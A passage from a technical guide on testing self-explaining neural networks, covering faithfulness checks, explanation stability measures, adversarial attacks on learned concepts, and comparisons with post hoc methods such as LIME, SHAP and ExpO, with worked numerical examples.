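In the earlier digit example, the model gave the class 7 a probability of 0.67. Setting the diagonal stroke's coefficients to zero in all three classes lowers this to 0.33. Doing the same for the horizontal bar alone lowers it to 0.59, and for the closed loop alone raises it to 0.72. The three features' coefficients for the 7 were 2.0, 0.4 and −1.0, and their correlation with the drops in probability is 0.99, counting the rise as a negative drop.

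The paper correlates the falls in output with its "relevance scores", which are the coefficients, but the falls should match the contributions. For the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ at (−1, 3), removing x₁ raises the output by 2 and removing x₂ lowers it by 3. The larger coefficient goes with the rise, so the correlation is −1 even though the model is linear. This will happen often with the UCI data, because the features were rescaled to a mean of zero and so are frequently negative. Using contributions in the test instead is an easy fix.

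### Why a plain sum always passes

The other difficulty goes deeper. In a plain sum, setting θᵢ to zero lowers the score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, because θᵢhᵢ is the term that disappears. This is true whatever the coefficients mean. The disguised version of x₁ + x₂, which the gradient penalty is meant to rule out, has the coefficients (4, −1) at (2, 3):

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 8 | −3 |
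| Fall when the coefficient is set to 0 | 8 | −3 |
| Fall when the feature is set to 0 and the model runs again | 2 | 3 |

The explanation gets a perfect score under the 2018 method, but judged by the last row, it overstates the first feature fourfold and has the wrong sign for the second. Any other coefficients that add up to 5 at this input, including random ones, would also get a perfect score under the 2018 method.

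The published correlations can be below 1 for two reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The softmax makes the relation between scores and probabilities nonlinear, and coefficients are not the same as contributions. LIME and SHAP scores are not terms in the sum that the test alters, so they can fail the test in ways that a SENN's contributions can't. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which explanation is more faithful.

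Setting the concept's value to zero inside the sum doesn't test faithfulness either. As in the earlier correction of the loop concept, the coefficients still come from the original input, so the score again falls by θᵢhᵢ. The test has to change the input itself. For a table, this means replacing the feature's value, preferably with values from other rows so that the new input is realistic. For an image, this could mean erasing part of the loop, checking that the encoder's value for "closed loop" drops while the others barely change, and then comparing the scores. This takes more work, and an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, but the model can fail this test.

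### Why building the explanation in is not enough

The explanation (4, −1) is faithful by construction only to the model's final step, which multiplies 4 by 2 and −1 by 3. The coefficient of 4 is 1 + x₂, and x₂ is 3, so three quarters of the coefficient came from the second feature, but the explanation attributes all of it to the first.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise" and must face the same tests as post hoc explanation. They cite the example of attention, the weights that a language model gives to different words. Researchers treated these weights as explanations because the model computes with them, until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect its reasoning.

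Many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe but don't defend. On that assumption, a method that explains (1, 1) and (4, −1) differently is unfaithful. The assumption is debatable, since two programs can reach the same answers in different ways. It still seems reasonable to test a SENN's coefficients against its behaviour, because people read them to predict what the model would do with a different input.

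Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines affect how a builder should run the tests. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They would be judging plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is. The second is that users' performance with the explanations should not be used to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation would be false.

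The other guideline is to measure the degree of faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies the model, so somebody will always find an input where it fails. Knowing how large the errors are for a particular model, task and region of the data is more useful than knowing that such an input exists.

### When the coefficients carry the answer

A SENN fails more badly when the bypass through the coefficient network carries the whole answer.

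In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this with a related kind of model, where a selector picks a few features and a predictor sees only those. They used one such method, L2X, to train a selector that picks a single pixel from each MNIST image. The predictor then named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show which digit it belongs to. The selector had recognised the digit and chosen a pixel whose position encoded it for the predictor.

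If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to a training objective that penalizes the number of selected features provably selects at most one feature per input.

To detect the problem, they built a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. It learns to classify images in which a coin toss decides whether each pixel is visible, so it never sees the selector's choices during training and can't learn the code. They then gave it the selected pixels:

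| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains the predictor on random selections, while BASE-X is a version that trains both parts together. The difference between the last two rows points to joint training as the cause. On chest X-rays of enlarged and normal hearts, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, where guessing would give about 50%.

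A common alternative is to train a new model on the selected features and measure how well it predicts. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new model can also learn the code. A SENN's contributions contain its coefficients, so training a classifier on the contributions can't show that the coefficients are faithful.

They also warn that the problem extends to a network that takes in an example and outputs the parameters of a linear model for it, as a SENN does. Suppose the task is to tell 7s from other digits, and the only concept is the amount of ink, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in every image. The coefficient network recognises the 7s and outputs a coefficient of 20 for them and −20 for everything else. The contributions are then at least 8 for 7s and at most −8 for other digits, so the classification is perfect. According to the explanations, ink counts strongly in favour of a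 7 in some images and strongly against it in others.

The gradient penalty does not prevent a model from classifying through its coefficients instead of its concepts. Suppose the concept is the amount of ink, and its coefficient is 20 around every 7 and −20 around every other digit. The coefficient changes only in the gap between them, where there are no training images, so the penalty is zero at every training image. The model also passes the sensitivity test, because adding a little ink to a 7 does raise the score at a rate of 20. The problem shows up when the concept is tested alone, because the amount of ink can hardly distinguish a 7 from a 3. Using an autoencoder to make the concepts informative doesn't rule out the problem either, because the weighted sum need not use that information.

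In a milder version of this problem, the explanation omits a single feature that the model uses. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which the sign of one feature, x₁₁, decides which of two formulas produces the label. REAL-X selected x₁₁ every time, while the other three methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the data set. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A model could use troponin to choose which image to rely on, while its explanation includes only that image.

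Suppose a SENN outputs x₁ when x₂ is positive and −x₁ when x₂ is negative. At (3, 2), the coefficients are (1, 0) and the output is 3. The coefficient, contribution and slope for x₂ are all zero, and so is the gradient penalty. But changing x₂ to −2 changes the output to −3, so x₂ does matter, though a test can only detect this if it changes x₂ enough to make it negative.

### Evidence from self-explaining graph networks

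The fullest evidence on whether built-in explanations are faithful comes from models that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Most self-explaining models of this kind select a small part of the graph, called a subgraph, and are supposed to predict from it alone. They are not SENNs, but they similarly have one component that produces an explanation and another that uses it.

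Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested three designs, one of them in two variants, on four data sets. One of their measures gives the model only the explanation and records how much its predicted probabilities change, with 0 for no change. As a baseline, they did the same with random subgraphs of equal size. These are some of the averages over five runs:

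| Model and data | Accuracy | Change with the model's explanation | Change with a random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, drug molecules (BBBP) | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GISST, drug molecules (BBBP) | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ProtGNN, mutagenic molecules (MUTAG) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PIGNN+P, artificial graphs (Ba2Motif) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Random subgraphs do as well as ProtGNN's explanations, although ProtGNN's result looks ideal on its own. PIGNN+P beat the random baseline on one data set but did worse than the baseline on another, where PIGNN+P classified every graph correctly. The GISST figure varied a lot between runs, so its deficit may be due to chance.

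Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the model's learned prototypes but lose that faithfulness when someone translates the prototypes back into atoms and bonds. A SENN with learned concepts has the same risk, since its contribution for concept 3 may be accurate even if "diagonal stroke" is the wrong name for that concept.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, combine two requirements, sufficiency and necessity, into a score from 0 to 100. An explanation is sufficient if changing everything else does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing the explanation does change the prediction. A design called GSAT classified one artificial data set with 100% accuracy, but its explanations scored 35.

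The score depends heavily on how the tester changes the graph. When the changes could swap in parts of other graphs, a design called LECI scored 81 on sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. When they could only delete connections, GSAT led by 84 to 82. These margins are within the spread between runs, but the paper also proves that two versions of the same measure can differ by the full range of the scale. One popular measure of necessity gave 18 to explanations that covered 30% of the graph and 21 to explanations that covered 90%, so it did not penalize padding an explanation with irrelevant parts. The paper's replacement measure gave them 54 and 34, respectively.

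They then looked for ways that information could reach the prediction without passing through the explanation. In many designs, "irrelevant" parts keep a small weight instead of zero, or the final step averages over the whole graph. Closing these gaps helped some models. Exact zeros raised the score of a design called RAGE from 33 to 46 on two data sets without lowering its accuracy. The same change cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% on another data set, because networks are hard to train with exact zeros. Even a model with no gaps can fail if its extractor picks a different subgraph when something irrelevant changes. A SENN can fail in the same way if its coefficient network gives different coefficients after an irrelevant change.

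*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct parallel to the ink example. Its artificial graphs contain red and blue nodes, and the task is to say whether blue is in the majority. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which carry no information. A model's extractor can count the colours, then output the violet node as its explanation if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the answer from that node. The model makes no errors, yet its explanations never include a red or blue node. The paper proves that such a solution is optimal for five published designs.

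Ordinary training also produced this failure, with settings that favoured short explanations. Three designs reached 98% to 100% accuracy on these graphs, and two of them gave examples of green and violet explanations. To measure the problem, the paper introduces a test called EST, which keeps the explanation, deletes varying amounts of the rest of the graph and rejects the explanation if any of these deletions changes the prediction. EST rejected between 59% and 87% of explanations on the coloured graphs. On MNIST digits converted to graphs, it rejected 99.5% of explanations from a design called SMGNN, which highlighted background pixels, and 2.4% from GSAT, which highlighted the digit. The failure is therefore avoidable, but a model with high accuracy can still have it.

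EST errs on the side of rejecting explanations, since deleting part of a graph may change the prediction just by making the graph unfamiliar to the model. It also can't detect when an explanation includes irrelevant parts of the graph. On a set of film reviews, each of GSAT's explanations was the entire graph, and EST rejected none of them.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes a quicker check, which is to feed the explanation back into the model as a new input and see whether the model explains it in the same way. Existing designs often gave a different explanation the second time, although the differences were mainly in unimportant connections. A similar check for a SENN on tabular data is to keep the features with the largest contributions, set the others to their averages and compare the new coefficients with the old ones.

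According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), many self-explainable graph neural networks search for the smallest subgraph that determines the class, whereas a faithful explanation would include every cause of the prediction. If a molecule contains two patterns, either of which is enough to make it toxic, the smallest explanation leaves one out. A sparsity penalty on a SENN's contributions could have the same effect.

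### A checklist for builders

1. **Change the input and run everything again.** Use small steps to test sensitivity, reference values to test removal, and large steps to find features that act as switches. Compare each change in the score with the change that the coefficients predict. Report the average error as well as the correlation, because coefficients that are all half the true slopes still have a correlation of 1. Keep the size and type of every change on record, since another choice may rank the models differently.

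2. **Use data with a known answer.** Generate labels from a formula such as x₁ + 3x₂, with features that vary independently, and see whether the coefficients come out near 1 and 3. Check the model's own slopes too, because a faithful explanation of a model that learned the wrong formula will also be wrong about the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, gives an example with medical insurance costs. A linear model trained to imitate a network accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in the real costs, less than the 78% of a linear model fitted to the costs directly. Another option is to plant a misleading cue. Gandini and Genoni used a confounded version of MNIST, on which test accuracy was only 34%, and integrated gradients and LIME exposed the reliance on the cue. Their analysis was mostly by eye, so it is only a small illustration.

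3. **Randomise the coefficients.** At each input, add a random vector that leaves the weighted sum unchanged. At (2, 3), for example, adding (1.5, −1) to (1, 1) gives (2.5, 0), and the output is still 5. Then repeat every faithfulness test. A test that gives the random coefficients the same result as the trained ones is measuring something else, and the 2018 removal test fails this check when it compares contributions with falls in the score.

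4. **Train baselines on the concepts alone.** Fit a linear model and a small network to the concept values, without the coefficients, and compare their accuracy on new data with the SENN's. A large gap means that information is reaching the prediction through the coefficient network. With raw features the small network is just a black box, so a swap is more informative. Combine the coefficients from one input with the feature values from another of a different class, and count how often the prediction follows the coefficients. If it nearly always does, the listed features are not what decides the class.

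## Testing whether similar inputs get similar explanations

People usually apply an explanation of one input to similar inputs as well. A doctor who reads that blood pressure raised one patient's risk score will expect the same for another patient with nearly identical values. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that this expectation can lead to a wrong decision if the explanation has changed.

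### The local Lipschitz estimate

To measure stability at an input x₀, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search a small neighbourhood for the input x with the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

This largest value is the local Lipschitz estimate. It is 0 if the coefficients stay constant throughout the neighbourhood, and it grows as they become less stable. For methods that explain raw features, the distance between the inputs replaces the distance between the concepts.

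Take the concepts h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁x₂ with the coefficients 2 and 2 + x₁. At (3, 1), the concepts are (4, 3) and the coefficients are (2, 5). Three neighbours give these ratios:

| Neighbour | Change in coefficients | Change in concepts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.1) | 0 | 0.316 | 0 |
| (3.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.71 |
| (3.1, 0.96) | 0.1 | 0.065 | 1.55 |

The last step raises x₁, which changes a coefficient, and lowers x₂ just enough to keep the concepts almost unchanged. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the largest ratio approaches 1.58. Testing only the first two neighbours would have given less than half of that. Every estimate is a lower bound, because a search can miss the neighbour with the largest ratio but can't overstate that ratio.

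The ratio can also be infinite. In the earlier model with the single concept x₁ + x₂, steps in some input directions change the coefficient but not the concept. A model with many pixels and few concepts has many such directions.

Small continuous steps make little sense for yes-or-no features, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x₀ only with real examples within a chosen distance for such data. If two examples lie 0.05 and 0.08 away and their coefficients differ from those at x₀ by 0.01 and 0.04, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, and the estimate is the larger ratio, 0.5. This version needs no search, but it is a weaker test because the worst neighbour may not be in the data.

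The radius needs care when a table codes yes and no as 1 and 0, because two rows that differ in one such answer are 1 apart and a radius of 0.1 excludes the pair. The 2018 paper shows one such pair from COMPAS, two people whose records differ only in whether they are African American. The SENN trained with the gradient penalty gave them consistent explanations.

### The comparisons of 2018

In a companion study, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured the stability of post hoc explanations for four kinds of data:

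| Data | Model explained | Post hoc methods | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI tables | random forest | LIME, SHAP | search within 0.1 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | LIME, SHAP | about 600 real test cases |
| MNIST | convolutional network | LIME, SHAP, occlusion and four gradient-based methods | search within 0.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet, a large image network | shown for saliency maps | search, a few images only |

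Most of the methods were unstable, and those that alter the input, such as LIME, were less stable than those that use gradients. LIME did especially badly on MNIST because it switches whole patches of the image on and off. The study plots its estimates but doesn't list the numbers. It presents them as a way to rank methods, since no single value is right for every application.

In the most striking case, the search started from a photograph of a bull mastiff and found a nearly indistinguishable copy with a very different saliency map. The ResNet gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy. Both maps were accurate, because the network's slopes differed between the two images even though its output was almost the same.

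The results for random forests are also hard to interpret because a forest's output changes in steps, and some of the variation in the explanations may come from those steps rather than from LIME or SHAP. The COMPAS test uses logistic regression, which is smooth, so it is a better check of LIME and SHAP themselves.

The SENN paper then compares SENN with the same post hoc methods on several data sets and reports that SENN was consistently and substantially more stable. It again gives the results only as a chart. In a separate illustration, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an MNIST digit. The convolutional network's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post hoc explanations changed visibly.

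### How fair the comparison was

The search favoured the post hoc methods. A SENN is differentiable from end to end, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search for its worst neighbour. For the other methods they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point from the results so far. They ran 40 trials for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the rest. A weaker search tends to find a smaller maximum, so the post hoc methods were probably less stable than reported.

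The ratios themselves are harder to compare when the SENN learns its concepts. On tables, its concepts are the raw features, so all methods divide by the same distance. With learned concepts, the SENN's ratio uses the distance between concepts as its denominator, while the other methods' ratios use the distance between pixels. Learned concepts also have no natural scale. Making every concept value ten times larger and every coefficient ten times smaller cuts the SENN's estimate to a hundredth without changing the model's predictions.

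Even on tabular data, this test compares different quantities, because it uses the SENN's coefficients while gradient times input and SHAP report contributions. For the linear model 10x, the coefficient never changes, so its estimate is 0. The contribution 10x changes ten times as fast as x, so its estimate is 10. The same model would therefore appear more stable when explained by its coefficient than by its contribution. If readers will see a SENN's contributions, the builder should test the stability of those.

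The post hoc methods in the MNIST illustration explained an ordinary convolutional network, so some of SENN's advantage may come from its being a smoother model. Running the same post hoc methods on the SENN would separate the effect of the smoother model from the effect of the explanation method.

The 2018 results are good evidence that common post hoc explanations can change sharply when the prediction does not, but weaker evidence of how much more stable a SENN is.

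Later measures address some of these problems. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses percentage changes, so that methods with different scales can be compared. However, this counts a coefficient's rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as much as a rise from 2 to 4. The paper also offers versions that divide by the change in the model's internal values or output score instead of the change in the input.

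Chen, Guo and colleagues argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that distances between explanations don't match what people notice, so they instead measure whether the top-ranked features stay the same. Suppose three features have contributions of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1. If the first two swap values, the Euclidean distance between the explanations is only 0.14, but a different feature ranks first. If the first contribution instead rises to 4.0, the distance is 1.0, but the order is unchanged.

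A maximum can also depend on a few unusual neighbours, so Subhash and colleagues discuss averaging over random neighbours instead. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) builds on such an average. Its index is 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in the explanation. The paper applies this index to input noise, retraining, gradual changes in the data and duplicated features, such as a temperature given in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. These changes are more varied and realistic than those in the 2018 test. But the basic index still depends on the scale of the explanation values. If d is 0.1, the index is 0.91, and if all the explanation values become ten times larger, it drops to 0.5.

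### An attack on the concepts

The Lipschitz estimate counts only changes in the coefficients as a fault, although the concepts are also part of the explanation. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the concepts instead in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*.

They used the original SENN code to train a model with 12 concepts on MNIST. Their attack starts from an image of one digit, such as a 9, and a target image of another, such as a 2. It then looks for an altered 9, x*, that minimises

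‖h(x*) − h(target)‖ + weight × prediction error for the label 9

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of the 2, and the second keeps the prediction at 9. The attack repeatedly takes a small step that lowers this sum, then brings every pixel back to within 0.3 of its original value. This limit is common for attacks on MNIST, but if pixels run from 0 to 1, it allows a visible change of almost a third of the range.

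The altered image still looked like a 9, and the model still classified it as one, but the image's concept values were now close to those of the 2. The coefficients hardly changed. This surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected the coefficient network to respond as it would to a 2.

They then attacked the whole test set, trying 100 random targets, and compared the distances between concept values. The altered images typically ended up closer to an image of a different digit than an unaltered image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. Someone who looks at the concepts to understand the model would therefore see evidence for the wrong digit.

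The Lipschitz estimate can't detect this attack because it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. The more the attack changes the concepts, the lower the ratio becomes and the more stable the explanation appears. For example, if the coefficients move by 0.1 and the concepts by 5, the ratio is 0.02.

Zheng and colleagues make this point with a second model, PrototypeDL, whose concepts are distances to learned prototypes. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so its Lipschitz estimate is always 0. In one example, an image of a 2 was 0.23 away from the nearest prototype, which was also a 2. After the attack, the model still classified the image as a 2, but the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the two prototypes of a 2 were 1.12 and 1.29 away.

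The SENN result is also relevant to faithfulness. The model multiplied concept values like those of a 2 by coefficients computed for a 9, and still classified the image as a 9. In these cases, the coefficients largely determined the class, as in the earlier example with the amount of ink. However, the attack was designed to find images that keep their label, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary images.

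The gradient penalty therefore constrains only the coefficients, because nothing limits how far the concepts may move for a given change in the input. Each contribution is a concept multiplied by its coefficient, so it can change even when the coefficient doesn't. With a fixed coefficient of 2.0, if a concept drops from 0.8 to 0.1, its contribution falls from 1.6 to 0.2. A better stability test divides each change by the distance between the inputs and reports the results for concepts, coefficients and contributions separately.

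### Making the concepts harder to attack

Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept encoder on attacked images or limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input. They did not test either remedy.

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, developed the first remedy for concept bottleneck models. Their attacks erase concepts from the explanation, add false ones or do both, while the prediction stays the same. In one example, an attack on a knee X-ray inflates the value for bone spurs but does not change the predicted severity of the disease. The false finding could lead to unnecessary medication or even surgery.

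Their defence, robust concept learning (RCL), adds two steps to training. The first alters each training image within a small limit to make the predicted concepts as wrong as possible. The second updates the model so that it predicts the correct concepts for the altered image as well as the original. In the hybrid version, only the concept encoder learns during the first half of training, and then the whole model trains at a lower learning rate.

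The table shows how many of the targeted concepts the erasure attack removed, on 500 test images per data set:

| Training | MNIST with concept labels | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then classes | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| RCL, together | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| RCL, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack, which ignores the concepts, removed at most 4%. We therefore learn little about a model's explanations by testing whether it resists ordinary attacks. The first two rows give reason for concern about SENNs, whose parts are usually trained together.

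RCL reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. One attack on the bird model both erased and introduced concepts. We can measure the overlap between the concept lists before and after the attack as the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. This overlap was 0.54 with hybrid RCL and 0.20 with ordinary joint training. The test attacks also resemble those used in training, so a different kind of attack might change the explanations more.

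Sinha and colleagues did not test RCL on a SENN. A builder without concept labels could penalise the distance between the concept values of the original and the altered image. The concept values would need a fixed range, because otherwise the model could lower this penalty just by shrinking them all.

*Birds look like cars* (2025), which studies attacks on networks designed to be interpretable, argues that labelling concepts also makes tampering easier to discover, because people can compare the names with the image. If an explanation lists a red wing and the bird is grey, anyone can see the error, whereas a change in "concept 3" is much harder to spot.

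More recent work mostly concerns wrong predictions. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) presents SPECTRA, a defence that trains the step from concepts to classes so that only a large change in the concepts can alter the class. It reportedly raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200, with a loss of accuracy of at most 2.2%. But the model has 312 concepts with values between 0 and 1, so no two sets of concept values can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model assigns two birds to different species, replacing one bird's concept values with the other's changes the predicted species, and that change is no larger than 17.7. So 4,200 can't be the true minimum. SPECTRA also does nothing to keep the concepts correct.

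In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier built on the same kind of image network. They used an image generator to make small general changes to images or to change specific concepts, such as a bird's wing colour. On bird images, the concept bottleneck's predictions changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every strength of change, although only the difference for changes to five concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler data set, both models' predictions hardly ever changed. They conclude that using concepts doesn't in itself make a model robust, but shifts where it is sensitive. A builder therefore has to test the stability of predictions and explanations separately.

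### When a steady explanation is wrong

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) note in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a method that gives the same explanation for every input gets a perfect stability score, however wrong the explanation is. They add that a poor score may reflect a real change in the model's decision boundary rather than a fault in the method.

Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income. Applicants at 39% and 41% are nearly identical, but debt decides the outcome only for the one at 41%. Giving both the same explanation would hide the 40% limit, which is the rule that matters most to them.

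When similar inputs get very different scores, a SENN's coefficients can't always stay the same, because the contributions have to add up to the score. If the only concept rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and the score jumps from 1 to 5, the coefficient has to rise from 0.5 to about 2.4. The builder can prevent this jump in the coefficient only by changing the model's predictions or by choosing a concept that also changes sharply where the score jumps.

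Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of explanations is determined by the robustness of the model they explain, so a robust model needs nothing extra to get robust explanations. This supports making the model smoother during training, which the gradient penalty often does in practice and the neighbourhood penalty of Plumb and colleagues is also meant to do.

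The alternative is to smooth only the explanation. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on three tabular data sets and found it the most stable of the methods they compared, by 12.7% on average, though not completely stable. According to Subhash and colleagues, averaging can also make an explanation more faithful, since raw gradients are often noisy. But averaging is misleading near a point where the model really does switch from one feature to another. For max(x₁, x₂), the average near a tie is about (½, ½), although the model uses only one feature on each side of the tie.

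An explanation's purpose determines how much of this variation it should show. In their companion study, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between debugging a model and learning about the phenomenon it models. Someone debugging an image classifier wants to know that it reacts to background noise, even if the reaction differs from one image to the next. Someone using the classifier to study a disease shown in the images wants only the image features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may need to vary less than the model does.

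*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives stability a larger role, arguing that a lack of robustness allows several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, and that robust explanations should help uncover the model's actual reasoning. This is persuasive when a model's output and slopes are smooth, because coefficients that change sharply between similar inputs must then be poor estimates of those slopes. But an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly robust, so robustness can't establish faithfulness.

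A more useful test compares the stability of the explanation with that of the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes such a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues for models that explain their answers in words. They add more and more noise to the input and check whether the answers and the explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. For a SENN, the builder can record the model's slopes along with its coefficients, both measured with respect to the concepts where possible:

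| Slopes | Coefficients | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | the explanation carries over to similar inputs, if it is faithful |
| steady | changing | the coefficients vary for no good reason |
| changing | changing | the model itself is uneven there |
| changing | steady | the explanation hides a change in the model |

Ranking by the Lipschitz estimate alone would put the last row above the third. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising stability only among explanations that are faithful enough. When choosing λ, the builder should first discard the models that fail the faithfulness tests, then look for the most stable of the rest.

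## Measuring built-in explanations against post hoc ones

After testing a SENN's explanations for faithfulness and stability, a builder still needs to know whether a post hoc method would have done better. That depends on which model the post hoc method explains.

### Three comparisons

A SENN's explanation can be compared with a post hoc explanation of the same SENN, of an ordinary black box, or of a black box trained to be easy to explain.

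| Post hoc explanation of | What a better score for the SENN shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| the same SENN | its coefficients describe this model better than an outside method does | whether another model would be easier to explain |
| an ordinary black box | the SENN and its explanation score better as a package | whether the explanation or a smoother model deserves the credit |
| a black box trained to be easy to explain | the SENN's structure helps more than a training penalty alone | whether this holds at other penalty strengths |

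A SENN's built-in explanation can be less accurate than a post hoc one even when both describe the SENN itself. For example, the version of x² without an offset has a coefficient of x. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, which predicts 8.7 at 2.9 and 9.3 at 3.1, while the real outputs are 8.41 and 9.61. Over the points 2.9, 3 and 3.1, the mean squared error is 0.06. A straight line fitted to the same three outputs has a slope of 6 and an error of about 0.00002, so it describes the model far better at these points than the coefficient does, even though the model uses the coefficient to compute its output.

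Plumb and colleagues call this average error "neighbourhood fidelity", and lower is better. They also report "point fidelity", the squared error at the input itself. A SENN's own explanation always scores 0 on point fidelity because its terms add up to the output, so this measure can't separate good coefficients from bad ones.

Most builders choose between a SENN and an ordinary black box, so the most practical comparison is between the SENN's own explanations and post hoc explanations of the black box. However, this comparison mixes the effect of the explanation method with the effect of the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared them this way in their MNIST illustration, where they found SENN more stable. Applying one post hoc method to both models separates the two effects, since any difference must then come from the models.

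The models should also be about equally accurate. A model that gives every patient a risk of 0.3 is useless, but its explanation, "no feature matters", has perfect fidelity and stability.

### Training a black box to be easy to explain

The neighbourhood penalty of Plumb and colleagues is part of a method called ExpO (explanation-based optimization). For each training input, ExpO draws random points nearby, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there by least squares, and uses the average squared error of the fit as the penalty. It adds the weighted penalty to the prediction error and differentiates the total, including through the linear fit. In the experiments, every feature had a standard deviation of 1, and the random shifts used to generate nearby points had a standard deviation of 0.5.

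Suppose the points are 2.5, 3 and 3.5. For x², the outputs are 6.25, 9 and 12.25, the best line is about 6x − 8.83, and the penalty is 0.014. A sharp kink such as 10·ReLU(x − 3) has a penalty of 1.4 at the same points, and any straight line has a penalty of 0. The gradient penalty for x² without an offset is much larger, 3 at x = 3, because the coefficient has to account for the whole output as well as match the slope. ExpO's line can use a different constant at every input.

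The fit needs more points than coefficients. Otherwise it could pass through every point, and the penalty would always be zero. Each training step therefore takes many extra runs of the network when there are many features. On a set of 515,345 songs with 90 features, the version that varies one feature at a time was twice as fast per iteration.

Plumb and colleagues set the penalty's weight relative to the prediction error. A setting of 0.1 means the penalty starts at a tenth of the prediction error, measured on one batch at the start of training. This makes the setting less dependent on the data and the network, and a builder could choose λ for a SENN in the same way.

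They compared networks trained with and without the penalty over 20 trials, using LIME to explain both. These are four of their seven regression data sets:

| Data | Prediction error, without → with | LIME's neighbourhood fidelity, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| Songs | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

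LIME described the penalised networks better on all four, with little or no loss of accuracy. The same was true for predicting deaths in hospital, where accuracy was 83.4% with the penalty and 83.0% without it. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the network's weights had almost no effect on the explanations, so they are not a substitute for a penalty on local curvature.

A second version of ExpO, the stability version, penalises any change in the output near an input. One NeurIPS reviewer of Plumb and colleagues wrote that the fidelity version makes a model behave linearly near an input, while the stability version makes it behave uniformly. On MNIST, the stability version kept accuracy at 99% and cut the average squared change in saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008. Some of that drop may come from the penalty shrinking the gradients. Because the measure squares the changes, making every gradient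 about 93 times smaller would produce the same drop even if the pattern in every map stayed the same. The published maps look cleaner, with more focus on pen strokes, so shrinkage is probably not the whole explanation.

### SENN against ExpO

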